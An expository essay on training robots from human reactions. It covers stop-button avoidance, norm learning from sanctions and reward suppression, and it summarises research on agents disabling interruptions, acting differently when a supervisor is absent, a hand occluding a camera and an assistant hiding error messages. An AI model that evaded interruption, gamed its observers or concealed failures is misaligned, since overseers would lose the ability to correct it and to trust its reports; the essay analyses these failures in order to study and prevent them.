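A penalty for interruptions can make a robot behave better, but it can also teach the robot to stay out of reach. In the corridor example, without a penalty for frowns, the brisk policy earns 6 points a trip and the patient one earns 4. Suppose the robot now loses 10 points whenever someone presses its stop button. If people stop the brisk robot on half of its trips, it averages 6 − 5 = 1 point, ignoring the time it spends standing still, and training favours patience. But the robot could drive just as briskly with its button close to the wall. If people then stop it on only one trip in ten, it averages 5 points, and training favours hiding the button, a form of suppression, over being patient.

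*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent can learn to avoid interruptions even without a penalty for being interrupted. The agent crosses a small simulated warehouse, earning 50 points for reaching the goal and losing 1 per step. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the attempt. A detour leads over a button that disables the interruptions. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, but only after the researchers changed it to learn from the action the agent actually carried out.

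In another test, the agent was penalized 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present, but not if the supervisor was absent. Both algorithms, including Rainbow, which had passed the interruption test, learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. A penalty for button presses creates the same problem in a corridor, because the robot isn't penalized for cutting in when nobody is close enough to press the button.

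In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) tried to solve both problems by not using a reward for this part of training. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent pauses and offers its "parent" two actions to choose from, and the parent can reject both. The parent also compares recorded clips of the agent's behaviour. Because the agent learns directly to predict which actions the parent prefers, there is no penalty it could escape by avoiding the parent.

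After 50 questions, the trained agent never pressed the button that disables interruptions in 100 trials. For the other test, Frye and Feige trained it only with the supervisor present and then removed the supervisor. In 100 trials, it never took the shortcut, and it still took the best permitted route in 96. In the other four, the supervisor's absence caused it to run into a wall.

These are good results, but the parent was a program that gave perfect feedback and would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoided interruption. A porter comparing two clips of a robot driving near a wall might not realise that in one of them the robot puts the stop button out of reach. The method prevents the kinds of avoidance that people can recognise, and a larger or less familiar environment would allow more kinds that they can't recognise.

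### Treating an interruption as evidence

The main alternative to a penalty is to treat the interruption as evidence about what people want. The robot stays uncertain about its true reward and updates its beliefs when someone presses the button. Leike and colleagues list this among the proposed solutions, citing Hadfield-Menell and others.

Suppose the robot is 80% sure that driving through the ward is fine. If it is right, the people there gain 4 points. If it is wrong, perhaps because staff are moving a patient, they lose 10. Disabling the button and driving on is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points on average. If the button works and the nurse presses it exactly when the robot is wrong, the average rises to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The robot therefore expects to do better by leaving the button working, even though it thinks it is probably right.

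This incentive disappears if the robot becomes too confident or the nurse makes too many mistakes. If the robot is 99% sure that a trip is harmless, the button prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points. If the nurse also stops 5% of the harmless trips, her mistakes lose about 0.2 points, so the robot would gain, by its own estimate, from disabling the button. A robot can be 99% sure and still be wrong, particularly if it has learned mostly in places where nobody could stop it.

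A designer can also bring the penalty back by accident, through the obvious approach of training a network to predict interruptions and subtracting points when it predicts one. The network will learn that people press the button more often when they can reach it, so the robot will get more reward by staying out of reach. The software has to estimate separately how bad the behaviour was and how easily someone could have stepped in, and only the first estimate should affect the reward.

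MILE's cost *c* could help with this if it depended on where people stand and which way the button faces. If the robot turned its button to the wall, *c* would rise, and the software would treat the lack of a button press as weaker evidence of approval. The robot would then gain little by hiding the button. Korkmaz and Bıyık use one fixed cost per task, so a hospital would have to measure how the cost varies, for example by asking staff to stop the robot from different positions during a trial.

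The hospital could also provide an emergency stop that has no effect on training and a separate handle or button for correcting the robot's driving. Technicians could then stop the robot without teaching it anything, while staff could still teach it through the other control. But people in a hurry will use whichever control is closer, so some of the most serious complaints would be left out of training.

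## Learning from the disapproval of third parties

When a robot carries a blood sample for a test a doctor ordered, a fast delivery inconveniences the people along its route. A robot that learned only from the doctor and the laboratory staff would learn to hurry, so it also needs to learn from the reactions of the people who have to make room for it.

Onlookers also react to things that don't affect them. A nurse who sees the robot cut in front of a man on crutches may call out "Let him through!" even though it isn't in her way. She is a third party upholding a norm that the doctor is breaking through the robot. He would probably never push past the man himself, but he is three floors away when the robot does it. Her reaction may also be easier to record than the man's, since he is busy keeping his balance and may have his back to the camera.

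### Disapproval as a sanction

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) uses the word "sanction" for any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, from gossip to coercion by the state. A sanction can affect other people even if its target never hears of it. If someone tells her friends that the president behaved appallingly, the friends change their idea of how a president should behave.

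Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, state this formally. Someone with memories *m* is sensitive to a sanction if remembering that another person met with disapproval for action *a* makes *a* less likely in a similar situation:

*p*(*a* | *m* with the sanction) < *p*(*a* | *m* without it).

They call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it among people who are mostly strangers. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it mainly because others do. The nurse's shout is therefore evidence of a norm rather than a norm in itself.

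The corridor robot in the earlier examples loses 3 points for each registered reaction, so it treats the shout as a fixed deduction for one turn and will keep making such turns if deliveries earn enough points. If the software instead treats the shout as a sanction for breaking a rule, it can try to infer the rule, perhaps "people on crutches go first", and apply it in wards where the robot has never offended anyone. It could also learn from sanctions aimed at other people, for example when a nurse tells a student not to run outside intensive care. But norms depend on roles. The same nurse expects an emergency team to run, and she may expect a cart to go more slowly than either.

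The strength of a sanction is a poor measure of harm. Leibo and colleagues describe a study in which Mathew and Boyd told Turkana herders in north-west Kenya stories about warriors who contributed little to a raid. The herders endorsed sanctions such as criticism, or refusing to lend an animal, significantly more often when the warrior was a coward than when he was unskilled. Onlookers may similarly forgive a robot that blocks a door because its sensor failed, but condemn one that blocks it because somebody told it to hurry.

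People also express disapproval to show which group they belong to. On social media this can lead to a pile-on whose supporters wrongly think everyone agrees with them, according to the 2024 paper. Porters who jeer at the robot together may be showing solidarity with a colleague who fears for his job. If so, their jeering is weak evidence of how the robot drives.

Both papers offer a theory built on the contested claim that people follow norms by completing familiar patterns rather than by maximising rewards. Leibo and colleagues argue mainly that the theory explains the known facts more simply than its rivals. A designer can use their account of sanctions without accepting the rest of the theory.

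### Learning a norm from who punishes whom

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that learn a group's norms from a public record of punishments. The paper compares these punishments to honking, which drivers broadly agree can be a reprimand. A shared database of honks could help self-driving cars learn the customs of a new city.

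In the simulation, an agent can zap any other agent within range. Each zap counts as disapproval, and each moment when an agent could have zapped another but didn't counts as approval. Every agent receives the full record of these events, including what the agent that could zap saw just beforehand, but no agent sees the others' rewards or policies.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, Ψ, which estimates from a scene *c* whether the group would punish the agent in it. Training minimises

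−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)),

where *z* is 1 if a zap followed and 0 if not. The agent also has a motive to punish in line with the group. When it zaps someone, it gains a bonus α if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and loses β if Ψ(*c*) is lower. In most of the experiments β was twice α. Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm. They learn to obey because a zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards costs them 10 points and removes them from the game for another 25.

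A scene can exceed the 0.5 threshold even if most opportunities to punish it pass without a zap. Zaps are rare, so the researchers gave the zaps as a group the same weight in training as the non-zaps. With that weighting, an ideal classifier's output exceeds 0.5 whenever a scene draws more punishment than average. If agents zap at 2% of all opportunities and at 5% of those where someone has just planted a blue berry, Ψ is about 0.72 for blue planting.

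The researchers used two games. In the first, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other berries, half get twice as much from green, and none prefers blue. Every agent would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can see who has been planting and which colour. In the second game, apples grow only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and cleaning takes time away from eating. To do well in either game, the group must agree on a project and stop its members from free-riding.

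Groups with the classifier earned more on average in both games than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. In the berry game, the leading colour came to cover more than half the field on average. The agents changed whom they zapped, so that planting the leading colour became safer than free-riding or planting another. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so less fighting does not explain these results.

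Which colour took the lead depended on chance. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who didn't, their classifiers learned this pattern. The bonus then led more agents to punish others for not planting blue, which made blue the safe choice. Some groups settled on blue, so all their members were enforcing it even though none of them preferred it to red or green.

Three variations on the cleaning game show what the method depends on. Setting α and β equal reduced the group's earnings slightly. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the public record, which suggests that a hospital should pool incidents across its fleet. The third variation matters most for a robot that keeps learning. The researchers normally froze the classifier after 50 million steps, but when they let it keep training,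 earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. They aren't certain why. One possibility is that once agents stopped free-riding, the record contained no more examples of anyone punishing it, so the classifier stopped predicting that the group would disapprove of it.

A corridor robot could forget in the same way. Once it stops cutting in front of people on crutches, nobody shouts at it, and a model trained only on recent recordings loses the evidence that cutting in was wrong. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the robot could then no longer adapt to changing norms. Mixing old recordings with new ones is probably the better compromise.

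The simulation made norms unusually easy to learn, because a single image of an agent showed by its colour what it had been doing. All the agents also had a built-in motive to punish with the group. The simulation treated every agent in range as an informed judge, but many bystanders are not informed.

### Rules that protect nobody

Some norms a robot meets have no practical purpose. For example, staff may insist that everyone keep left in a corridor where keeping right would work just as well. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that such rules can help a group learn to enforce the rules that matter.

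Groups of eight simulated agents collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. Some groups had no rules. In a second set of groups, eating a poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the colour that the other agents saw. An agent that zapped a marked agent gained a net 15 points, and its target lost 35. An agent that zapped an unmarked one lost 20. In a third set, eating berries of one harmless colour also triggered the mark.

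Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. The rule against eating it helped, and adding the silly rule helped more. Agents with two rules broke them more often at first, which gave everyone more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one rule, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some groups with one rule also relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while those with two did not. But the extra rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training, partly because even a justified punishment lowered the group's total by a net 20 points.

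This is weak evidence about robots, which don't need to learn to punish anyone. The environment also supplied the rules and marked every offender, so the agents never had to work out what the norms were. But the study illustrates a problem for designers. The two rules looked the same to the agents, because breaking either led to the same punishment. A robot likewise can't tell from frowns alone whether a rule protects patients or is only a custom. It should still follow a custom like keeping left, because doing so takes almost no effort. If a rule delays urgent samples or forces someone to detour, the hospital needs other evidence that the rule is worth keeping.

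### A robot that sided with an absent owner

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, tested norm learning on a real robot arm. They told a Baxter robot to clear a table, and as it went to throw away a red object, a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!" The software inferred that the robot must not throw away this object, that the object belongs to this user, and that the robot must not throw away this user's things in general. The robot then correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same user and did not throw them away. When a second user ordered it to throw one of them away, the robot refused and apologised.

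The first user was now a third party to that order, and the robot followed the norm rather than the wishes of the person in front of it. But when the second user claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away. A norm learned this way protects absent people only to the extent that the robot can check such claims.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the system had to learn three rules. When told to throw everything away unless a rule forbade it, it made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. After being told what was allowed for only a quarter of the blocks, the system predicted 79% of permissions correctly, compared with 58% for assuming everything was allowed. Its accuracy was 76% when it was also unsure who owned what.

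So a robot can learn a lot from a few corrections if its software represents rules explicitly. But these corrections were clear, and came either in words or from a program. The nurse's "Let him through!" is more ambiguous, because it could apply to people on crutches, patients in general, or only this man, who is late for surgery. Tan and colleagues' system also had no way to resolve conflicts between norms and could not learn by watching people correct one another.

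Norms learned in one place may not hold in another, since even within one hospital, people in different units can disagree about the same delivery robot.

### Whose disapproval counts

Leibo and colleagues (2024) recommend that the people whose sanctions train an AI system be representative of its users. A delivery robot's users are mostly the people who send and receive the samples, so the hospital should instead aim for a representative group of the people the robot affects, including patients who avoid the corridor because of it.

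How bystanders' reactions are counted can decide what the robot learns. Suppose 50 staff each pass the robot 20 times a day, and 500 visitors each pass it once. If every encounter counts equally, staff have two-thirds of the influence. If every person counts equally, they have 9%. Staff can argue that they put up with the robot all day, and visitors can argue that they are more often frail or lost. Counting people instead of encounters also requires the robot to recognise them when they return, which needs their consent.

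Some people will try to mislead the robot. The 2024 paper cites Tay, a chatbot that a coordinated group of users taught to speak offensively, and recommends checking whether someone is a trustworthy guide to the norm before learning from them. It also suggests that a system can learn a new norm immediately but apply it only after tests. If the corridor robot waited a month before applying a new norm, porters who scowled for a week to mislead it would have little effect.

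### One loud objector and many silent people

Suppose one visitor complains loudly that the robot passes too close, and 30 others who saw it pass the same way show no reaction. If people who object show it 20% of the time, the best estimate is that about 16% of people object (1/31 ÷ 0.2). The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to over 80%, so the objection could be rare or shared by most visitors. If 300 people had shown no reaction instead of 30, the upper limit would be about 9%.

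People have good reasons to stay silent even when they object. Complaining takes effort, and everyone benefits from a better robot, so each person can leave the complaining to someone else. Leibo and colleagues expect the same problem in communities that share a chatbot.

A lone objector can also be right. She may be the only person in a wheelchair who uses the corridor at that hour, and the others may have no view on how close is too close for her. The hospital should therefore check the log after the first complaint to see how much room the robot left, rather than wait for more people to agree.

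### For and against following the majority

The simplest policy is to do whatever most people seem to accept. It stops a few loud people from setting the rules, and staff can easily understand and check it. It averages out errors in individual reactions. If each reaction has a 60% chance of correctly showing whether most people accept a behaviour, the majority of 25 independent reactions is right about 85% of the time. The policy also fits the idea of a norm as something that strangers broadly agree to enforce.

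One objection is that a majority count ignores how much each person is affected. Suppose the robot drives along the wall with the handrail, which leaves the middle of the corridor free. Of every 100 people, 95 gain 0.1 points each, and the five who need the handrail have to let go of it and lose 5 points each. The majority favours this route by 95 to 5, but the route does 25 points of harm and only 9.5 points of good. It is hard to judge the size of a loss from people's faces, but the robot can log who had to let go of the rail.

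A majority can also maintain a norm that few of its members want, as the groups that planted blue berries did. If a robot treats people stepping aside as acceptance and drives accordingly, more people will have to step aside, and others will copy them. Giving way to machines could then become the convention in the corridor, though nobody chose it.

Norms can also change faster than one would expect from counting how many people follow them. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group. A fleet of robots that always follows the current majority reinforces the existing norm, and so could delay a change that people would welcome.

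Majority weighting works well for choosing which side of the corridor to use, where agreement matters more than the choice itself, but it is a bad way to decide how much risk or discomfort to impose on a few people for the convenience of the rest.

### Telling a norm from a prejudice

A prejudice that enough people enforce is by definition a norm, so an agent can't distinguish prejudices from other norms by counting reactions. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what a society considers appropriate can be discriminatory. They cite Babcock and colleagues, who found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. If a delivery robot learns from reactions whom to ask for help with loading or cleaning, it may find that women agree more often and frown less, and give them most of the extra work.

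One test is to compare reactions when the robot behaves the same way towards different people. If onlookers frown when the robot waits for a man in shabby clothes but not when it waits for a man in a suit, they are reacting to the man. But some legitimate norms also depend on who is involved, such as letting a patient on crutches go before a healthy visitor. The hospital can't learn which differences should matter from the reactions it is checking, so it has to decide in advance which ones may matter, such as urgency and difficulty walking, and which may not, such as race, sex and dress.

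Requiring people to explain their disapproval would help less than it seems. People consistently apply many reasonable norms that they can't put into words, such as how close to stand to someone, and people with a prejudice can often give a respectable reason for it.

### When the user and the bystanders disagree

People can customise their own AI assistants, but Leibo and colleagues think the group's norms apply as soon as an assistant deals with anyone else. For a delivery robot, this suggests setting limits based on bystanders' interests and letting the user choose what the robot does within them. The hospital might require the robot to leave a metre of space and never to make a bed stop. The doctor could then ask for the fastest trip that meets both conditions, but could not allow the robot to make a bed stop to save time.

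Fixed limits will sometimes be wrong, because bystanders can't see what the robot is carrying. Most people who frown at the robot for pushing through would probably change their minds if they knew it was carrying blood for a patient who is bleeding heavily. The robot could show a flashing light on such trips, so that onlookers judge it by the norms for emergencies. The hospital would have to control who can turn the light on and check afterwards whether each trip was urgent. Otherwise every sender would have a reason to use it, and people in the corridor would soon stop moving aside for it.

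## How an agent comes to suppress reactions instead of avoiding what causes them

A robot that loses points when people frown can raise its score by doing fewer things that make them frown, or by behaving so that its camera records fewer of their frowns. If the score depends only on recorded frowns, training rewards both equally. Researchers debated a version of this problem long before they trained robots on facial expressions.

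### A machine rewarded for happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines far cleverer than people emotions to make them safe. By emotions he meant values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. He preferred this to laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he thought would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more powerful machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't.

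Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. A corridor robot scored on the average reaction of the people it meets has a milder incentive of the same kind, because its score improves when the most annoyed visitors start taking the stairs to avoid it.

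Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of failure in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

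The two men had argued about a draft of the chapter by email in June 2006. Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which smiley faces would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also called the scenario contradictory, because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. A later blog post, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, suggests that most lay people would agree with him.

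Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a weak machine can't make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count as happiness. By the time it can make them, it will make so many that they outweigh its programmers' frowns. In a second email, Yudkowsky (2006) added that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. Any program can tell a photograph of a smile from a drawing of one because the pixels differ, but neither picture comes with a label showing whether it should count as happiness. The machine has to extrapolate from its training examples, and many different rules fit the same examples.

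Yudkowsky is right about this, and greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem. A machine could understand what its designers meant and still be trained to pursue whatever the recogniser accepts. A corridor robot rewarded for smiles could earn reward by parking in front of a poster of smiling nurses. But his argument shows only that such a failure is possible, not that every recogniser would fail or that smiley faces would be the result. Hibbard was right that a better recogniser could reject smiley faces. By 2004 he had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning from people's agreement, which lets people correct some of its mistakes. Yudkowsky thought this version had the same flaw, since the machine could produce tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

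Even a perfect recogniser would not prevent another problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine built to his design would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered this the real error in his proposal, and the argument about smiley faces moot. A delivery robot can't modify people in this way, but it can influence which of their reactions its camera records.

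### Three ways to the laboratory

Suppose the corridor robot can choose among three ways of driving. The numbers are again made up. Each bump does 10 points of harm, and everyone who is bumped reacts, but the software deducts the 10 points only if it records the reaction.

| Way of driving | Points before bumps | Trips with a bump | Reactions recorded | Recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
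| Careful | 6 | 1% | 100% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 8 | 30% | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fast, from behind | 7.5 | 30% | 20% | 6.9 | 4.5 |

Training favours driving fast from behind, the worst of the three. It takes slightly longer than ordinary fast driving and bumps just as many people. Training favours it only because most of them are facing away from the camera when they react. A manager would see recorded bumps fall from 30% of trips with ordinary fast driving to 6%, and might conclude that the robot had become more considerate.

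If the software records a share *q* of the reactions from behind, that way of driving scores 7.5 − 3*q*. This is higher than the careful robot's 5.9 whenever *q* is below about 53%, so a robot can score more by concealing reactions than by driving carefully, even if the software records half of those from behind.

The robot only needs to try each way of driving and keep the one that scores best. It needs no information about its camera or about whether people dislike being bumped. After 30 trips of each kind, driving from behind would have a higher average recorded score than careful driving about 97% of the time.

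Raising the penalty can make careful driving score higher, but it also makes concealment more valuable. With a penalty of *c* points, careful driving scores 6 − 0.01*c* and driving from behind scores 7.5 − 0.06*c*, so the careful robot does better once *c* exceeds 30. But approaching from behind improves the fast robot's recorded score by 1.9 when the penalty is 10 points, and by 6.7 when it is 30. If the robot then finds an approach from which the camera records fewer than one reaction in 30, it will have fewer recorded bumps than the careful robot, and no penalty will make careful driving score higher.

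Suppression becomes worthwhile only when the robot's own choices affect which reactions go unrecorded. If the software missed half of the reactions however the robot drove, fast driving would score 6.5, driving from behind 6.0 and careful driving about 5.95. Training would then favour bumping people, but the robot would gain nothing by approaching from behind. In the table, by contrast, the robot gives up half a point per trip to keep reactions to its bumps from being recorded.

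### How a robot can reduce reactions without behaving better

The robot could hide the event by approaching from behind. It could also clip the wheel of a bed while the porter can't see over the mattress. He feels a jolt and assumes the floor caused it. Better cameras wouldn't help, because he has no reason to react to the robot.

The robot can also avoid observers, for example by cutting in on people only after the nurse who would have shouted at it has left. The simulated agents that took a forbidden shortcut only when their supervisor was absent had learned to do this, and a robot that keeps its stop button against the wall avoids interruptions in a similar way. Avoiding people isn't always suppression, though, because a robot that waits until the corridor is empty also avoids bumping into anyone.

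A robot that has to inconvenience somebody can choose people who are less likely to complain. Suppose it must delay either a surgeon or a frail patient at a doorway, and it loses 10 points for a registered complaint. The surgeon would complain 60% of the time and the patient 10%, so the robot expects to lose 6 points for delaying the surgeon and 1 for delaying the patient. It will make the patient wait, even if waiting is much harder for her.

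A robot can suppress a reaction after the event by soothing or distracting the person. It might apologise, play a tune or show a smiling face on its screen just as someone it has bumped turns round. They may have noticed everything and still be hurt, but frown less.

Finally, a robot can discourage people from expressing what they think. Suppose it stops and asks what is wrong whenever someone frowns, blocking the corridor for ten seconds each time. The questions seem considerate, but staff who use the corridor every day will learn not to frown. This case is the closest to the error Hibbard conceded, because the robot improves its score by changing people's behaviour. A robot trained on the return from single trips is rewarded little for such a slow change. But a hospital could unintentionally select for this behaviour by trying several versions of the software for a month each and keeping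 the one that ended with the fewest frowns.

### What apologies do

Experiments on robots that apologise after errors give some idea of how well soothing might work. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot at the start and again after a success, a scripted failure, an apology, and a short period of reflection. The apology restored part of the lost trust. It improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence, so they felt better about the interaction but still doubted the robot's reliability. Apologies worked better when the robot was making a delivery than when it was giving information. Participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it.

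An apology can thus make people feel better about a robot that is no more reliable than before. Suppose the time the corridor robot spends apologising loses it 0.2 points per trip, but the apology halves the chance of a visible reaction after a bump. Driving fast and apologising then has a recorded score of 8 − 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.3, compared with 5.9 for careful driving, even though the fast robot still bumps someone on 30% of its trips.

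Some of the improvement may be real, since most people would rather be bumped and get an apology than be bumped and ignored. If an apology halved the harm of a bump, 6.3 would also be the true score, and the robot would be right to drive fast and apologise. But the same drop in frowns could occur if apologies reduced frowning without reducing harm, so the designer needs some other way to judge how much harm remains.

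What a robot says after a failure affects how people judge it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews research in which detailed explanations of a failure worked better than generic acknowledgements, and better still with an apology. People also trusted a robot more if it tried to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing. That is a reason to reward repairs, but it also means a token attempt can improve people's opinion without undoing the damage. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026), Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test humorous apologies. They expect these to restore more trust than plain ones after a minor error, and this advantage to shrink or reverse after a serious one.

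Earlier experiments also suggest that how well an apology works depends on how people explain the failure and when the robot responds. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), Sebo and colleagues found that an apology can help repair trust when people attribute an error to a lack of competence. Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency in which a robot guided people out of a building. Fewer people followed the robot if it tried to repair their trust after its mistake than if it tried during the mistake. A robot that learned from people's reactions could learn which timing works best, whether or not it deserved trust.

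Apologies seem to become less effective when repeated. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments with apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After three violations of trust, none had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. A robot's apologies would therefore probably stop working on hospital staff who meet it every day, while a visitor might hear only one. The robot could learn to drive carefully around staff but to bump into visitors and apologise.

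This is indirect evidence about suppression, because the experiments measured trust rather than frowns and don't show that a robot would learn to apologise through trial and error.

### When people judge only what they can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can favour appearances over results when people see only part of what an agent does, a condition called partial observability. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), commonly used to train chatbots. In its simple form, a person compares two examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Software infers a reward function that would explain many such choices, and training adjusts the agent to increase that reward.

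Let *G*(*s*) be the true return from a sequence of events *s*. The person doesn't see *s* itself, only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log or a video. She forms a belief *B* about what might have happened, and judges the sequence by its expected return under that belief:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′), summed over every sequence *s*′ that might have happened.

Standard RLHF treats *G*_obs as the true return, as if she had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore favours the policy with the highest average *G*_obs (*J*_obs) rather than the one with the highest average true return (*J*).

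Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the person's judgement. The overestimation error is *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*), and the underestimation error is *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). They use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J*_obs. It looks better partly because people overestimate it more.
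- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower *J*. It sacrifices real value to stop people from underestimating it.

A policy is "deceptive" here if it systematically causes false beliefs because doing so improves its score, even without any intention to deceive. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on the week's work in 15 minutes, but instead uses the whole hour to describe it in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what to do next.

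The theorem applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy that is.

The proof takes a few steps. For any policy,

*J*_obs − *J* = average *E*⁺ − average *E*⁻.

The policy that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. This means that its average overestimation error is higher, its average underestimation error is lower, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher *J*_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower *J* is called overjustification.

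The same algebra applies if the score comes from a camera. Driving fast from behind has a recorded score of 6.9 and a true score of 4.5, so the software overestimates it by an average of 2.4 points, while it doesn't overestimate careful driving. Choosing to drive fast from behind is therefore deceptive inflation. A hospital could cause overjustification by deducting points for every minute the robot spends out of sight of the ceiling cameras. The robot might then take a long detour past the cameras even when the shortest corridor is empty, and deliver its samples late.

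### The hidden error message

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The person judging the assistant sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error message, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

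Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success. When the log mentions only the drivers, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (worth 1 point in total) and that it hid a failure (worth −5), so she values such a log at the average, −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4, and she values it correctly. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better than reporting it.

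| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True average | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries to install CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. If a hidden failure subtracts *r* more points than an open one, training favours hiding unless the person puts the probability that a missing message means a hidden failure above 5/(5 + *r*), which is about 83% when *r* = 1.

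More suspicion can also make things worse. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, and the person is 90% sure that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but she values it at −4.4 because she suspects the assistant of hiding a failure. Trying the installation and reporting any error is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification.

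In the other example, the assistant has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log normally shows a message only if the second installation fails. If the person reading it is 90% sure that silence means success, doing nothing is worth 1 point but looks worth 5.5. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 3 points but looks worth 2.75, so the assistant learns to skip the work. This counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Software that treats a bystander's silence as satisfaction makes the same mistake. If the person is only 10% sure that silence means success, the assistant learns to produce a long log that she doesn't want to read.

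Lang and colleagues trained agents in both settings with a simulated person. In the CUDA example, the agents switched between honesty and concealment exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, their behavior matched the theory in all but four cases.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so a real agent may never find the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues also assume that people judge the same way over time, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that teaches people to keep quiet. A policy would look exactly as good as it is to a person who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. Experienced porters may come closer to this than visitors because they know how the robot tends to drive. But their knowledge won't improve the robot's training if the camera misses their faces.

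### A hand in front of a camera

A simulated robot hand provided an early example of deceptive inflation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, built with DeepMind's safety team, that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

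In an experiment OpenAI reported, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The evaluators couldn't judge depth well from the video, and training rewarded what looked right to them. Adding thick white lines to the picture as depth cues fixed the problem. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happened, so the example shows only that training can find such a policy.

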